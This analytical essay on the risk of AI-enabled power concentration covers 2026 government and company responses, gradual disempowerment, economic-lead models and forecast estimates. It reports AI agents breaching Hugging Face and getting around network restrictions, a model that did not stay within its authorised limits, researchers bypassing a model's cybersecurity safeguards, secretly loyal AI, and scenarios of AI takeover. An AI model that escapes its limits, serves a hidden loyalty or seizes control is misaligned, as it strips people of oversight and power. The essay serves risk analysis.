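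The government caused the suspension, but its reasons are disputed. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other companies' public models could find them too.

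*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another possible motive, a fear that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. That account came from a single source, and Anthropic said officials never raised the matter. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the government based the order on its own assessment of the risks. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House (S&P Global, 2026).

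Hoefer distinguishes two tests a government could use to decide whether to restrict a new model. The first is whether the model lets an adversary do much that existing models don't. The second is whether it has any dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence depends on the first test. The second is easier to apply, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do, but it would cover nearly every advanced model. The government has published no standard that connects evaluation results to restrictions, so outsiders can't tell which test it used.

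It is unclear how far the order was a response to a jump in capability. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of Claude. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills. He also notes that Hegseth, the Secretary of War, treated the order as proof that he had been right to get rid of Anthropic. A forecaster who counts the case as evidence that governments respond to capability jumps should give it less than full weight.

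The government relaxed the order in stages. In late June it let about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* shows that officials listed the approved organisations in an annex to their letter. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional filter that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of tests. Mythos 5 stayed restricted to vetted organisations.

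This was the fastest binding response of the year, but it did little to reduce anyone's lead. The order did not bar American employees from using the models or Anthropic from training new ones. Customers lost access for 19 days, so the gap between insiders and everyone else widened. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 Pro had almost the same score on Epoch AI's index, could keep selling its own models. The first outsiders to regain access to Mythos 5 were ones the government had approved.

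The order also matters for the exclusive-access route to a coup. Although it targeted foreign nationals rather than the president's opponents, it showed that officials could take a model away from everyone with one private letter. Kessler said such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences. An intervention quick enough to matter in a fast takeoff will probably involve few people, and the lack of checks makes it easier to abuse.

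The courts might limit this power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain". Export law covers the release of a technology to a foreigner, but someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the model. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, a week before the government lifted it.

Even a temporary order can have a lasting effect on companies. The president's June executive order on AI set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on which partners get it early. When a congressman asked what would make the next company join, Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they didn't take part. The government gained influence over releases without buying a share in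 any company or passing a law, which is close to what Cheng and Katzke predicted.

### Other responses in 2026

Most of the year's other responses were slower or voluntary.

| Date | What prompted it | Response | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview's hacking ability | Anthropic restricts the model to about 50 organisations | No, the company's choice |
| June 12 | Launch of Fable 5 and a reported way around its safeguards | Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off foreign users | Yes, until June 30 |
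| July 23 | Breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, disclosed July 21 | Two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Not passed by late November |
| August 18 | The breach, and concern about GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | No, the company's choice |
| September 1 | Astra reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyber risk | OpenAI limits its strongest hacking functions to a few testers | No, the company's own policy |
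| By September 25 | An agent gets around network restrictions on September 20 | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | No, the company's choice |
| September 29 | The summer's incidents | Six companies sign a White House accord | No |
| September 30 | Unclear | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation of AI companies | Not yet |
| October 4 | The accord | Trump creates the Super Intelligence Force | Creates no new duties for companies |
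| December 31 | The accord | Deadline for companies to hire outside safety auditors | Unclear |
| January 1, 2027 | Predates the summer's incidents | New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI takes effect | Yes |

The FTC investigation may not belong in the table. Reuters reported that an official had confirmed the investigation, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. If Axios is right, the breach can't have caused the investigation.

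OpenAI's pauses are better evidence that a leader will sometimes slow down. *Path to Astra* (2026) says that OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. The Associated Press reported that the company went further in September and paused training of its latest models. According to OpenAI's own statement, the pause also covered evaluations and any other use of its most capable models with tools. This broader pause matters for power concentration because it restricts what insiders can do, while a delayed release restricts only outsiders. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

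These pauses probably narrowed OpenAI's lead a little. At the recent pace of progress, a company that stopped training completely for two weeks would miss about a 1.1-fold gain in effective compute, and at ten times that pace about a 2.4-fold gain. OpenAI stopped only part of its training in August, so it lost less. The September pause covered more, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon five days after the Associated Press reported the pause. But only OpenAI could decide when its safeguards were good enough to resume, and a chief executive planning a coup would not have to pause.

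Pausing also gets more expensive as the companies grow. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80% of which it can't cancel. According to Inc. Russia, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the company could not risk falling behind its rivals, and complained that almost none of the proposals for limiting the speed of development were workable. A pause by the leading company spreads power if its rivals continue, but the prospect of losing its lead also gives that company a reason not to pause.

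The White House has tried to make the technology safer without slowing it. In the September accord, companies promised to work with independent auditors and try to prevent their AI from hacking other systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. By early December, the Super Intelligence Force had given them until the end of the month to hire those auditors. Auditors could help expose a secret loyalty if they examined internal models as well as released ones. But the deadline falls 163 days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and the accord is voluntary.

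The Force also has little reason to reduce the American lead. Its chairman, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has said that "the risk of not being first is high" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026) and has rejected a pause (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). So far, the federal response to alarming AI capabilities has been to protect the country's lead over China while bringing the companies closer to the government. The Force reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, and its leaders include the chairman of the FTC and Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. For a forecaster worried about an executive coup, this coordination has drawbacks as well as benefits, because the president gains influence over several agencies that might otherwise act separately.

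Many of the responses in the table followed the discovery of a failure. A model secretly loyal to an executive would presumably behave well in public and avoid breaking into other companies, so it would provide no such warning. The 2026 events are fairly good evidence that accidents prompt pauses, but weaker evidence that a large lead does.

### Bills in Congress and the time they would take

Public pressure is strong. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote in the November midterms. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Those measures can slow the growth of computing power, which would do more to delay an explosion based on new hardware than one based on software. Democrats won both houses of Congress,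 but a Republican president can veto their bills.

The AI Kill Switch Act was proposed within days of the Hugging Face breach, but it might not apply to that incident. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began during an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might also not apply to an executive's private use of an unreleased model.

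Later bills address the risk factors discussed here more directly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would create a new federal regulator with power to block dangerous models. The strongest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before even internal use. It would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. If these provisions worked, this one law would reduce several risk factors together, because it would make a software-only explosion less likely, keep human witnesses in the laboratory and give outsiders a view of internal models.

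Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. That delay is five times as long as the entire burst of software progress in the bumpy scenario. Only the power to issue emergency orders to halt would begin almost immediately, and it would belong to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can fire at will.

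## Gradual routes to concentration, and AI takeover as a rival outcome

An emergency order can halt a training run but can do little about power that shifts over decades as companies and governments replace people with AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that even small, steady improvements in AI could undermine human influence over the economy, culture and the state. People exert some of this influence deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The rest exists because economies and governments need people to run them, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people reasonably content. AI that replaces human work and thinking would weaken both kinds.

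Gradual disempowerment doesn't always count as power concentration because it could end with every human losing power to AI systems, as 80,000 Hours notes. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* adds that it could happen even if developers keep AI systems from seeking power.

### How power could shift without a coup

Most people's bargaining power comes mainly from their labour. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes labour as a valuable good that nobody can seize, although a government can lock up the worker. 80,000 Hours estimates that about half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, is paid for labour. If AI did the same work, much of that money could go to the AI's owners instead.

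Automating all jobs may take a long time. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that all jobs would be fully automated only by 2116. Wages could even rise for a while if the few tasks that still needed people became a bottleneck.

As wages shrink, governments would depend less on taxes from workers and more on those from AI companies, which could make them like the oil-funded rulers Binder describes. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison, citing Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, which have spent much of their oil income on public jobs and subsidies. The Gulf states are better evidence that a government can make its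 citizens comfortable without giving them much say.

Hadshar told Qureshi about a similar future for the United States, in which elections would continue but party insiders would choose the candidates with the help of AI systems biased towards the companies that run them. Nobody would have a job, and voters would pick whoever offered the best handouts. A small group of oligarchs would decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believed.

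Wealth would also buy more influence than it does now. A billionaire who wants a million workers today has to find people who have the right skills and are willing to work for him, and large organisations are hard to manage. With enough chips, he could copy AI workers instead. Hadshar expects this to strengthen the feedback between wealth and power, though a shortage of chips would slow it down.

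People might resist all this if they understood it, but their understanding could get worse too. They may come to rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them. Qureshi objected that people would distrust what an AI told them about powerful people. Hadshar replied that events may move too fast for anyone to follow without AI, and that she worries more about journalists and judges than about the general public. She conceded that very unreliable AI might be safer than slightly biased AI, because people would stop using it. AI could also help ordinary people coordinate, which would give the majority more power than it has today.

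These changes may reinforce one another. *Memetic Capture* (2026) describes a loop in which distorted culture distorts politics, distorted politics leads to bad economic regulation, and bad regulation speeds up the adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. It cites the effect of social media algorithms on politics, which makes the first step plausible but is little evidence for the others. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests that the process could begin before AI replaces anyone. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the AI has too much influence over what those teams produce, important work could drift away from human values.

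These routes can happen without a fast takeoff, but only if AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. A decades-long stall in progress would make both the gradual routes and a software-only explosion less likely. The two are therefore positively correlated through a common cause, even if neither affects the other.

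### RAND's model of a permanent economic lead

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asks when a temporary lead in AI becomes permanent. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which a leader's gains keep producing further gains, so that the follower can't restore the balance without a large outside shock. His model has two blocs and tracks the gaps between them in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how widely their economies use it) and hardware (chips, data centres and energy). Each gap is a logarithm, so zero means that the blocs are equal. Once the initial head start has faded, and while hardware is plentiful, the gaps change at these rates:

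Technology: aT + βD

Deployment: ρT + bD

Hardware: μY + cH

*T*, *D* and *H* are the three gaps, and *Y* is the resulting gap in income. *b* and *c* are negative because followers catch up. Copying also tends to make *a* negative, but *a* is positive if better AI speeds up AI research so much that the leader's technical lead widens by itself. Sytsma treats a positive *a* as an intelligence explosion. *β* measures how much the leader learns from using its AI, *ρ* how much deployment grows as AI improves, and *μ* how much extra income goes into hardware.

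Even if a is negative, the lead grows when βρ is greater than ab, meaning that learning and deployment feed each other faster than the follower catches up. When hardware limits deployment, H replaces D in the technology equation. If investment also responds quickly, the lead then grows when:

βμ > a(c + μ)

In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, a and c are −0.2, β is 0.9 and μ is 0.1. The left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the lead grows even though the follower catches up quickly in both technology and hardware. But a μ of 0.1 means investing 10% of GDP a year in AI infrastructure, which Sytsma likens to wartime mobilisation. With the other values unchanged, the lead fades unless μ is above about 0.036, or 3.6% of GDP.

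Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time, with most inputs drawn at random from wide ranges and a head start of three to 24 months for the leader. In 2,024 runs, or 51%, the leader's income became 100 times the follower's. The lead tended to fade in 21% of runs. It tended to grow in the remaining 28%, but so slowly that the leader was on average about 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start hardly changed how often leads faded, and mainly made growing leads larger. When investment responded quickly, 46% of runs reached a 100-fold gap after a three-month head start, compared with 62% after a 24-month one.

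Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had an explosion and 82 did not. Sytsma drew values of a evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so across all runs, about 2,500 should have had an explosion and 1,500 should not. By this calculation, about 78% of the runs with an explosion reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of those without one.

That contrast is partly built into the model, because a positive value of a means by definition that the technical gap adds to its own growth. An explosion that spread quickly to rivals would not fit this definition. Sytsma set the upper limit for a by assuming that half of software progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up stays with the leader. If companies shared more of their progress, the limit would be lower.

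He also drew the inputs without correlation. But a bloc that sells its AI everywhere may learn more from its use and also make the AI easier to copy, so a high β might come with a more negative a. Export controls and secrecy could slow the follower's progress in technology, deployment and hardware at once. The first link makes runaway leads rarer and the second makes extreme outcomes of both kinds more common, so the effect on the 51% is unclear.

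The gradual route leaves more time to respond. In a blog post also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma finds that the median time to reach a 100-fold gap is about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one. He also tested what happens if the follower responds once the leader is five times richer. A strong attempt to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware prevented a 100-fold gap within the 20 years in 93% of the cases without an explosion, but only 12% of those with one.

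Sytsma lists many limits of his model. He assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and works as intended, and he leaves out alliances, institutional responses and explicit trade in goods. He also fixes the rate at which followers catch up. If that rate rose as the gap widened, he notes, fewer leads would grow, and some runaway leads would level off. The model measures income rather than power, and it doesn't show who controls the richer bloc. Even a 100-fold income gap would not be AI power concentration if that bloc were a working democracy that left other countries alone.

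### Outgrowing the rest of the world

As explained earlier, a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow a trading bloc of all the others, and the United States has about a quarter. Forethought suggests that AI could raise this to about 70%, based on the eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output during the Industrial Revolution. Eight times a quarter is more than the whole, so the comparison works only if it is applied to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, or 73% of the total. The United States and its allies together already have more than half, but several governments would share that advantage.

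No country makes everything it needs, and chips in particular depend on suppliers around the world. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still produce more than all the others combined, and could demand better terms by threatening to stop trading. Forethought thinks a gradual separation is more plausible.

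The spread of technology is a stronger objection, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. In Forethought's example, workers in Germany use instructions from American AI to build robots with existing German machines. Those robots, and the robots they build, are then in Germany. The German factories may keep most of the gains if several American companies compete for this business, but a single AI company could charge enough to take most of them. One company's large capability lead over its domestic rivals therefore makes it more likely that the leading country outgrows the world, and it also helps that company's executives at home.

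A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's essay argues that automated research would sharply reduce leaks and spying. In the commenter's view, even a small nation could then outgrow the rest of the world if it began its intelligence explosion years, or perhaps only months, before anyone else, and if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This version of the argument depends on an intelligence explosion, so it doesn't add a separate gradual route to concentration.

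A coalition might also hesitate to outgrow the rest of the world because doing so would set a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought doubts that this would stop a single country, whose government can prevent any faction from breaking away. A dictator would have even less to fear from such a split than a democratic government, which is another reason a coup makes outgrowing the world more likely. Treating a coup and outgrowing the world as independent therefore underestimates the chance that both happen.

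### If the explosion never happens

The gradual routes change how much a software-only explosion matters. If P(E) is the probability of an explosion, the total risk of power concentration is:

Total risk = P(E) × risk with an explosion + (1 − P(E)) × risk without one

The table uses invented numbers. In both rows, the risk is 20% with an explosion.

| Risk without an explosion | Total if an explosion has a 20% chance | Total if an explosion has a 60% chance |
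|---|---|---|
| 12% | 13.6% | 16.8% |
| 2% | 5.6% | 12.8% |

Tripling the chance of an explosion adds only 3.2 percentage points in the first row, because power often becomes concentrated without one. In the second row it adds 7.2 points and more than doubles the total. The routes in the first row are substitutes, in the economic sense that closing one often leaves another open. Two forecasters who agree on how dangerous an explosion is can therefore disagree on how much preventing one would help.

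RAND's simulation is much closer to the second row, since a 100-fold gap was about 14 times as common with an explosion as without. But the simulation covers only 20 years and looks only at the gap between blocs. It leaves out the loss of bargaining power inside a country, which could concentrate power even if no bloc were far ahead. Over a century, the first row might be the better guide.

The formula can mislead if gradual concentration also makes a sudden seizure of power easier. 80,000 Hours argues that wealth helps people gain political influence and set up a power grab, that control of a government or leading company helps them amass more wealth, and that public confusion makes both easier. In its illustrative scenario, which combines these routes, an intelligence explosion gives one company an early lead, but its executives never need a coup. Within a few years, AI companies pay most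 federal taxes, and the executives' AI systems control the information that reaches everyone else.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that gradual concentration has a 30% chance of being well advanced when an explosion could happen, that the explosion has a 40% chance, and that the two are independent. The risk of lasting control by a small group is 2% with neither and 15% with only one. The total then depends on the risk when both occur:

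| Risk with both | Total risk | Reduction from preventing the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 17% (close substitutes) | 9.8% | 3.9 points |
| 28% (additive) | 11.1% | 5.2 points |
| 50% (compounding) | 13.7% | 7.8 points |

Preventing the explosion helps twice as much in the bottom row as in the top row. The bottom row seems more realistic for coups, because a plotter gains a great deal from an explosion if the public has already lost the power to strike and the government already depends on his company. The top row may fit economic dominance better, since a company that already controls most of the economy has less to gain from an explosion.

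Timing also creates a negative link, because an explosion in the next few years would probably come before workers had lost much bargaining power, while one in 2050 might not. But the explosion would speed up automation, so an early one could cause the economic and political changes afterwards. A forecaster who counts only changes before the explosion would miss these.

### AI takeover as a competing outcome

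Misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and users don't want. If it took permanent control, no group of people could hold that control, so AI takeover and lasting human power concentration can't both happen. A fast takeoff probably makes AI takeover more likely, because it gives developers less time to find and fix misalignment. AI takeover can therefore replace some of the human power concentration that a fast takeoff would otherwise cause.

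In an invented example, AI takeover has a 5% chance in a slow takeoff and a 30% chance in a fast one. If AI takeover doesn't happen, the chance that people concentrate power is 15% after a slow takeoff and 25% after a fast one. The overall chance of human power concentration is then 14.3% in a slow takeoff and 17.5% in a fast one. If the chance of AI takeover in a fast takeoff is 50% instead, the 17.5% falls to 12.5%. Human power concentration would then be less likely overall in a fast takeoff than in a slow one, even though it is more likely in the cases where AI doesn't take over.

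The table gives the likely sign of each link between the two outcomes. The signs are based on arguments, and nobody has measured how strong the links are.

| Link | Sign | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff to AI takeover | Positive | Less time for testing |
| AI takeover to human power concentration | Negative | Only one can have lasting control |
| Fear of misalignment to coup attempts | Negative | The AI might turn on the plotter |
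| Fear of misalignment to gradual concentration | Negative | Companies and governments deploy less AI |
| Struggle for control to AI takeover | Positive | Rivals take more risks |
| Coup attempt to AI takeover | Positive | The plotter has to trust the AI |
| One group's secure control to later AI takeover | Probably negative | Less pressure to neglect safety |
| Poor detection of hidden goals to both outcomes | Positive | Secret loyalties and misaligned goals both escape notice |

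The people most willing to attempt a coup may be the least cautious, and so the least deterred by fear that their AI will disobey them. That fear could also fade if researchers learn to make AI reliably obedient. AI takeover would then be less likely, but a would-be dictator would have one less reason to hold back. Some safety work avoids this trade-off. 80,000 Hours points out that alignment audits, which check AI systems for hidden objectives, make it harder for either people or AI systems to tamper with a system's objectives.

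How competition affects the risk of AI takeover depends on whether anyone has already won. 80,000 Hours argues that a sole developer would have no rivals pushing it to neglect safety, which might lower that risk. But trying to become the sole developer raises the stakes for everyone and may make powerful people more willing to take risks. A group with secure control of its own country would also still face foreign competition, unless the country were far enough ahead to end that too.

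Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, argues that a coup attempt could allow misaligned AI to take over. The plotter has to let AI systems seize power for him, and he can't easily use people to supervise them because most people would oppose his plan. Misaligned systems could then keep the power for themselves. If they hand it to him instead, that is evidence that they were aligned. Finnveden therefore expects successful human coups to happen mostly in futures where AI takeover was already unlikely. If so, preventing such a coup would usually lead to a future with neither a human coup nor an AI takeover.

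The strength of this evidence depends on how misaligned AI would behave. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI used in a coup has a 30% chance of being misaligned, and that an aligned system leaves the plotter in charge half the time. If a misaligned system leaves him in charge only 10% of the time, seeing him in charge lowers the chance of misalignment from 30% to 8%. But a misaligned system might find a human leader useful, perhaps for dealing with other countries, and wait before removing him. If it also leaves him in apparent control half the time, his success is no evidence of alignment, and the chance of misalignment stays at 30%.

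A forecaster has to decide how to classify a dictator who believes he is in charge while his AI waits to replace him. If his rule is only temporary, the case belongs under AI takeover, because the definition of power concentration requires lasting control. Counting it under both headings would make her estimate of total risk too high.

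## Published estimates and the dependence they assume

Most published estimates relevant to AI power concentration are for related events, such as a coup in one country, a drop in a democracy's score on an index, or a totalitarian world government. Forecasters rarely state what they assumed about dependence between risk factors, but readers can often infer it from their methods.

### Davidson's 10% for a coup in the United States

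In August 2025, the host of AXRP asked Tom Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup in the United States was. Davidson said 10%, without giving a time period, and added that the number was "very made up".

Davidson explained why the figure wasn't much higher or lower. He thought it fairly likely that very few companies will develop superintelligent AI and that, unless the government takes control of how they use it, power will stay with chief executives who face few effective checks. He also thought it fairly likely that many of those executives will want somewhat more influence than they have. He was less sure that an executive would do something egregious, such as ordering a secret loyalty, before the world had put safeguards in place, or that the plan would then work. He suggested about 40% for each of these two steps.

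If the second 40% assumes that the first step has happened, the two together have a 16% chance. Getting from 16% to 10% requires the likely conditions to have a joint probability of about 63%, for example four conditions at 89% each. Davidson didn't do this calculation and was only aiming for the right range.

If the second 40% is instead a marginal probability, the chance of both steps could be anywhere from zero to 40%. The two steps are probably positively correlated, because an executive who meets no safeguards when he orders the loyalty is also less likely to meet them later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safeguards are equally likely to be weak or strong, and that each step has a 60% chance if they are weak and a 20% chance if they are strong. Each step still has a 40% chance on average, but both happen 20% of the time, which raises the final estimate from 10% to 12.5%. The correlation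 could also be negative, because the executives most willing to try may be reckless ones, whose plots are more likely to fail.

Both steps describe a plot inside a company. At the end of his answer, Davidson remarked that a president could also stage a coup, and that perhaps he should add the two routes and raise his estimate. If each route has a 10% chance (the figure for the president is invented), adding them gives 20%. That is the chance of at least one coup only if the two never both occur. If they are independent, the chance is 19%, and if both occur in 5% of futures, it is 15%.

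Davidson's two steps don't account for the possibility that a president has already taken power by the time the executive is ready. His figure is closer to the chance that a company plot would succeed if nobody else had taken power first. Weak safeguards and an automated army would help a president as well as an executive, so the overlap between the two routes may be large. Adding their probabilities would count the overlapping futures twice, even though only one group can end up in charge.

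A coup in the United States would also fall short of control of the world. The probability of world control by this route is the 10% multiplied by the chance of domination given a coup, not the overall chance of domination, because a dictator could pursue domination more easily than a democratic government could.

### LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments), and members of the public. At its launch, the panel had 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the Institute reweighted to represent the United States. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarises the panel's ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The summary gives median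 answers but not how many people answered each question.

Many questions called for separate forecasts under different scenarios. In 2030, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, but can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one.

The question closest to power concentration was how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian. Two of them, China and Russia, already are, according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. With no scenario specified, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the number to stay at about two through 2040. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three do.

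These two answers are also evidence of how the experts think the countries' risks are related. If each of the eight countries independently had a 12% chance of becoming authoritarian, there would be a 25% chance that at least two would and a 6% chance that at least three would. The forecasts are very close to these figures. If a common cause such as cheap surveillance usually affected many countries at once, three or more should be nearly as likely as two or more. But independence also implies a 64% chance that at least one country becomes authoritarian. If the experts' figure for that is much lower, they expect the countries to become authoritarian together to some extent.

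The event differs greatly from a coup by a small group. The index sorts countries into full democracies, flawed democracies, hybrid regimes and authoritarian regimes. A country could become authoritarian for reasons unrelated to AI, and could later recover. Democracy Without Borders reports that the United States' score fell again in the 2025 edition, but a country is classed as authoritarian only if it scores 4 or lower out of 10. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 55 forecasters expected the American score to be about 7.1 in 2040.

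On the same site, a difference between two questions can easily be mistaken for dependence. In Metaculus' *What fraction of the world's population will live in a democracy* (2021), 29 forecasters put the share in 2040 at 52.5%. On a related question, 36 forecasters put the amount of democracy five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence at 13.2%. The second question may use a stricter definition of democracy, in which case its figure could be low with or without AI. The gap between the figures therefore doesn't establish that forecasters expect such AI to destroy most of the world's democracies.

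LEAP also asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The US order against Anthropic's models came two days after the survey closed and wouldn't have counted, because the models were already public.

Forecasters who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act. Those who expected a later one argued that voluntary restraint makes government action less necessary. The two groups therefore disagree about whether company caution is associated with earlier or later regulation, which the median forecast of 2030 does not show.

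The experts don't seem to think governments will wait for a disaster. They gave a 62% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that the event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031, far below the 50% chance they gave for a restricted release by 2030.

### What the gap between scenarios means

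LEAP's clearest comparison between scenarios is for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, rather than for power concentration. A dictatorship that killed few people wouldn't count as such a catastrophe.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | Not given |

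The overall figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The Institute describes the difference between the scenarios as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

The overall figure should be an average of the scenario figures, weighted by how likely each scenario is. If every scenario is at least as risky as the slow one, an expert with the 2050 answers in the table can give rapid progress at most a 25% chance, because 25% × 5% + 75% × 1% already equals the overall figure of 2%. This is only a rough check, since group medians don't have to be consistent with each other, as one person's answers do.

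An earlier LEAP result can't be used to confirm the 25%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert's figure for the rapid scenario was 23%, but the question had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. The blogger titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* why the answers can't serve as probabilities. For example, an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would still answer 23%. The Institute corrected its wording and maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

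Even a perfectly worded survey would measure only what forecasters believe about dependence. Measuring dependence itself would require data from many cases of fast and slow AI progress, including what happened to power in each, and nobody has such data. A forecaster who has read that rapid AI progress overwhelms institutions will give a higher number for the rapid scenario, but her answer adds no new evidence that the claim is true. In their written comments, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They may agree because the argument is good or because they have read the same sources.

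The rapid scenario also combines several risk factors. It includes AI that is as good as people at physical work, which automated enforcement would need, and AI that could do research. The higher forecasts don't show which of these worried the experts.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* has a related difficulty. It plots survey answers from 350 foreign policy experts on two axes, one for frontier AI capabilities in 2035 and one for how countries govern AI. The plot can show whether experts who expect concentrated capabilities also expect weak governance, but such a correlation between opinions could arise because some people are gloomier than others. The Council's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that almost all of the experts thought governments were failing to keep pace and AI companies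 were already gaining power relative to the public sector.

### The Delphi study's 18% by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports another survey, which asked about power centralization directly. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. For "power centralization", they put an average of 18% on the catastrophic level by late 2030 if companies and governments carry on as before, and 11% if they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

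On the scale in MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, the top level, "catastrophic", includes authoritarian lock-in but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion. The experts were to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so an AI monopoly that overcharged its customers by more than $100 billion might qualify even if it left democratic institutions intact. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different harms at each level may not be equally bad. They also caution that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI, and each expert rated only risks in their own field.

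The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this joint probability, and they warn readers not to infer it because the outcomes are likely correlated. The individual estimates imply only that the chance of at least one catastrophe is no lower than 21.5%, the estimate for the most likely risk. The categories also overlap, so a coup with autonomous weapons could count as both power centralization and a weapons risk.

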